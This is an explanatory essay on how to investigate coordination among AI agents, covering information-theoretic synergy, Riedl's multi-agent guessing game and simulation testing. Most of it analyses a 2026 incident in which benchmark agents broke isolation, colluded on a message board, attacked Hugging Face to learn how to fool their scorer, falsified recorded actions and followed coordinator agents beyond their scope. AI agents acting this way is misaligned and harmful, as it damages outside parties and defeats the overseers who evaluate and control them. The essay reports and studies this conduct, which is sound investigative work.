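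A group of agents can also share information that no pair of them shares. Suppose A holds its price when B and C made the same move, and cuts it when they made different moves. If B and C choose independently by coin toss, neither B's move nor C's alone carries any information about A's, but together they determine it and so provide 1 bit of information. Researchers call information that several sources provide only jointly *synergy*.

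In a large population, chance also produces apparent links. A hundred sellers form 9,900 ordered pairs, so a test with a 5% false positive rate would find about 495 links even if every seller ignored the others.

### Riedl's guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) uses synergy to ask when a set of LLM agents is more than a collection of individuals. In the main experiments, ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

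If all ten agents always made the same guess, their total would be a multiple of ten, so they could never reach a target such as 53. They would also tend to overshoot and then undershoot together. To succeed, they need to behave differently in complementary ways. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%, while more randomness in the model's choices raised the odds.

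Riedl compared groups of agents under three prompts. The control prompt contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with an occupation, personality traits and values. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. S is positive when the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the agents' individual guesses do when their contributions are added together. The measure can miss synergy when agents duplicate each other's information, because it subtracts the duplicated part several times. Riedl therefore adds tests on pairs and groups of three.

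To rule out patterns due to chance, Riedl recalculated the measures on shuffled data. One kind of shuffle mixed up the agents' identities. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time relative to everyone else's, which kept each agent's own habits but destroyed any coordination between agents.

Groups in all three conditions showed synergy, but in the control groups the agents' contributions were poorly aligned with the task. Personas gave agents stable differences, and only the groups also instructed to think about others combined such differences with complementary contributions. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that performance improves only when the agents are both coordinated and different from one another.

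Riedl randomised the prompts, so the experiment is good evidence that prompts can change how a group coordinates. The measures are weaker evidence of influence, and Riedl doesn't claim that they show causal direction beyond the order of events in time. They also don't show what any agent was trying to do. An agent with a cautious persona might change its guess in small steps and one with a bold persona in large steps, and the group could benefit from this difference without any agent intending it. Riedl doesn't attribute human-like thinking to the agents or claim that a group does better than one agent would.

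### The records an investigator needs

These tests require more than a list of actions. For the hundred sellers, an investigator would want at least the following.

| Record | What she can establish with it | What may go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Identities** | Which agent sent a message or set a price | One seller with three names looks like three sellers that agree |
| **Messages, with times and readers** | What each agent knew before it acted | She mistakes a reply for a proposal |
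| **Instructions** | What the owner asked for | She credits A with an aim that its owner wrote |
| **Reasoning text** | What the agent considered before it acted | She has to infer every belief from prices |
| **Model versions** | Which agents share a model, and what to run in a replay | She takes the habits of one model for an agreement |

Messages and reasoning text are evidence of different things. A seller that writes "we should all hold our prices" may be trying to persuade the others, whatever it plans to do itself. A model has less reason to flatter an audience when it writes for its own use before acting, but an investigator still has to test whether that text guides the action.

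The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants investigators of serious incidents to find out which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants them to trace the behaviour to particular training runs where possible. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

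### Testing a simulation against deployment

An investigator can simulate as many separate groups as her resources allow, but the results are evidence about real agents only if the simulated ones behave similarly. Suppose the real sellers charge 10 on 80% of days, and she adjusts her simulation until its sellers do too. That match isn't evidence of similarity, because she produced it. She should compare a behavior she didn't adjust the simulation to match, such as how long price wars last.

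A harder test is whether the same change has the same effect in the simulation as in the real market. Suppose owners in the real market have restarted a seller 20 times, and in 18 cases it was charging 10 again within two days. If simulated sellers return to 10 that quickly after 17 of 20 restarts, the simulation captures whatever restores the price. If they do so after only 6, the simulation leaves something out, even if its average price is correct.

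The number of agents also matters. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, which the others would then join. No board would appear in 99% of simulations with 100 agents, but among 20,000 agents, at least one would start a board about 86% of the time. Even a hundred small simulations might all show no board when the large deployment had one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but many began exchanging messages, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records.

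METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events up to 13 July. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

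METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer, the program that marks the tasks, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool it.

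This belief was apparently false. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have submitted the answers they had. An investigator who assumed the agents knew this would have found the attack pointless, or looked for a more sinister purpose.

### How strong the evidence for the motive is

Much of the evidence comes from the agents' reasoning text. METR chose 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. It had other AI agents read their transcripts and label each one with every motive they found.

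| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **A solution, or records of other agents' attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or credentials** | 66 |
| **Opportunistic exploration** | 44 |
| **An assignment from another agent, or division of labour** | 25 |
| **Resetting the program the agent had to attack** | 25 |
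| **Helping peers or the group** | 21 |

These figures add up to 367 labels, nearly four per agent. At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so the table alone can't show which motive was more important. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, calls learning about the scorer the most common reason, which is a weaker claim than calling it the main one.

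METR's analysis agents also assigned each of the 100 agents a primary motive: understanding the scorer for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to distinguish and that it had no time to inspect the labels carefully. If 15 agents were wrongly given the first motive instead of the second, the two would be about equally common. The 100 agents all joined at about the same time, and those that started the attack may have had other reasons.

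The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, made errors that took time to notice, and might have misled the investigators. METR is less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident that people could examine by hand.

The original text has some advantages as evidence. The agents wrote it before acting, and METR's search found no attempts to manipulate it to fool the scorer. By contrast, agents falsified the recorded actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

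The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first provided about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A sample chosen for its connection with the attack could easily make the attack look more central to the agents' aims than it was. The later set included nearly every agent that had used the board. METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action behind them and found the probable author of six more. This settled an earlier doubt about whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent.

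### Answers, assignments and helping others

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI gives a similar explanation in its August technical report. It describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, and calls this behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

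In both explanations, the agents were trying to pass the evaluation, but the explanations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face to help them do so. METR's is somewhat more convincing, because an agent that wanted only an answer had little reason to continue once it could produce one. But some agents may have been looking for a solution that would count as legitimate, and others may have wanted earlier transcripts for clues about the scorer. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, however, so it may just have run out of time.

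OpenAI's evidence that impossible tasks led the agents to join the board is stronger. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task in this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one outside it. Opportunity may explain part of this difference, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

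Some agents appeared to want to help the others. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked their own runs in experiments that could benefit only the others. But many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would reject them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another cancelled an experiment because it judged the risk to its own task too great. Helping others evidently mattered to some agents, but the examples don't show that they would have given up a good chance of success to help.

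The habit of cooperating may also have come from training. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to channels they weren't supposed to use. It found that serious unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs behind the internal model. This would explain why agents were ready to cooperate, but it fits either account of what they wanted from Hugging Face.

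Influence from other agents is harder to assess. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack. One noted that its actions were outside the intended scope but continued, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The coordinators also assigned work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Like the ninety sellers that copy the ten largest, some participants may have had little reason of their own to attack Hugging Face.

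### The replay nobody could run

An investigator who could repeat the incident would create many separate boards. She would give the agents on some boards a full description of the scorer, give those on others an acceptable solution to every task, and leave the rest unchanged. If METR is right, the description should stop most of the attacks. That result alone wouldn't prove METR right, because the description would also reveal that the agents could already submit their answers. The investigator would also need boards on which the scorer really did check transcripts. She would have to give every agent on a board the same treatment, because an agent that learned how the scorer worked would probably tell the others.

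METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it had run only about one in twenty of the agents. The 700 attackers also shared one main board, so they are closer to one observation than to 700 for questions about how the group influenced its members.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The original tests were therefore a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in ChatGPT. But a rare behaviour can still matter at scale. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, for example, 10,000 runs would still produce about ten cases.

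The result is less informative about motives. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the comparison doesn't show which change caused the difference. The new conditions might have made the model less intent on passing by any means, or left it equally intent but less willing to break rules. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator could give the model an impossible task under the production conditions, with a harmless way to cheat that no instruction forbids, and see whether it cheats.
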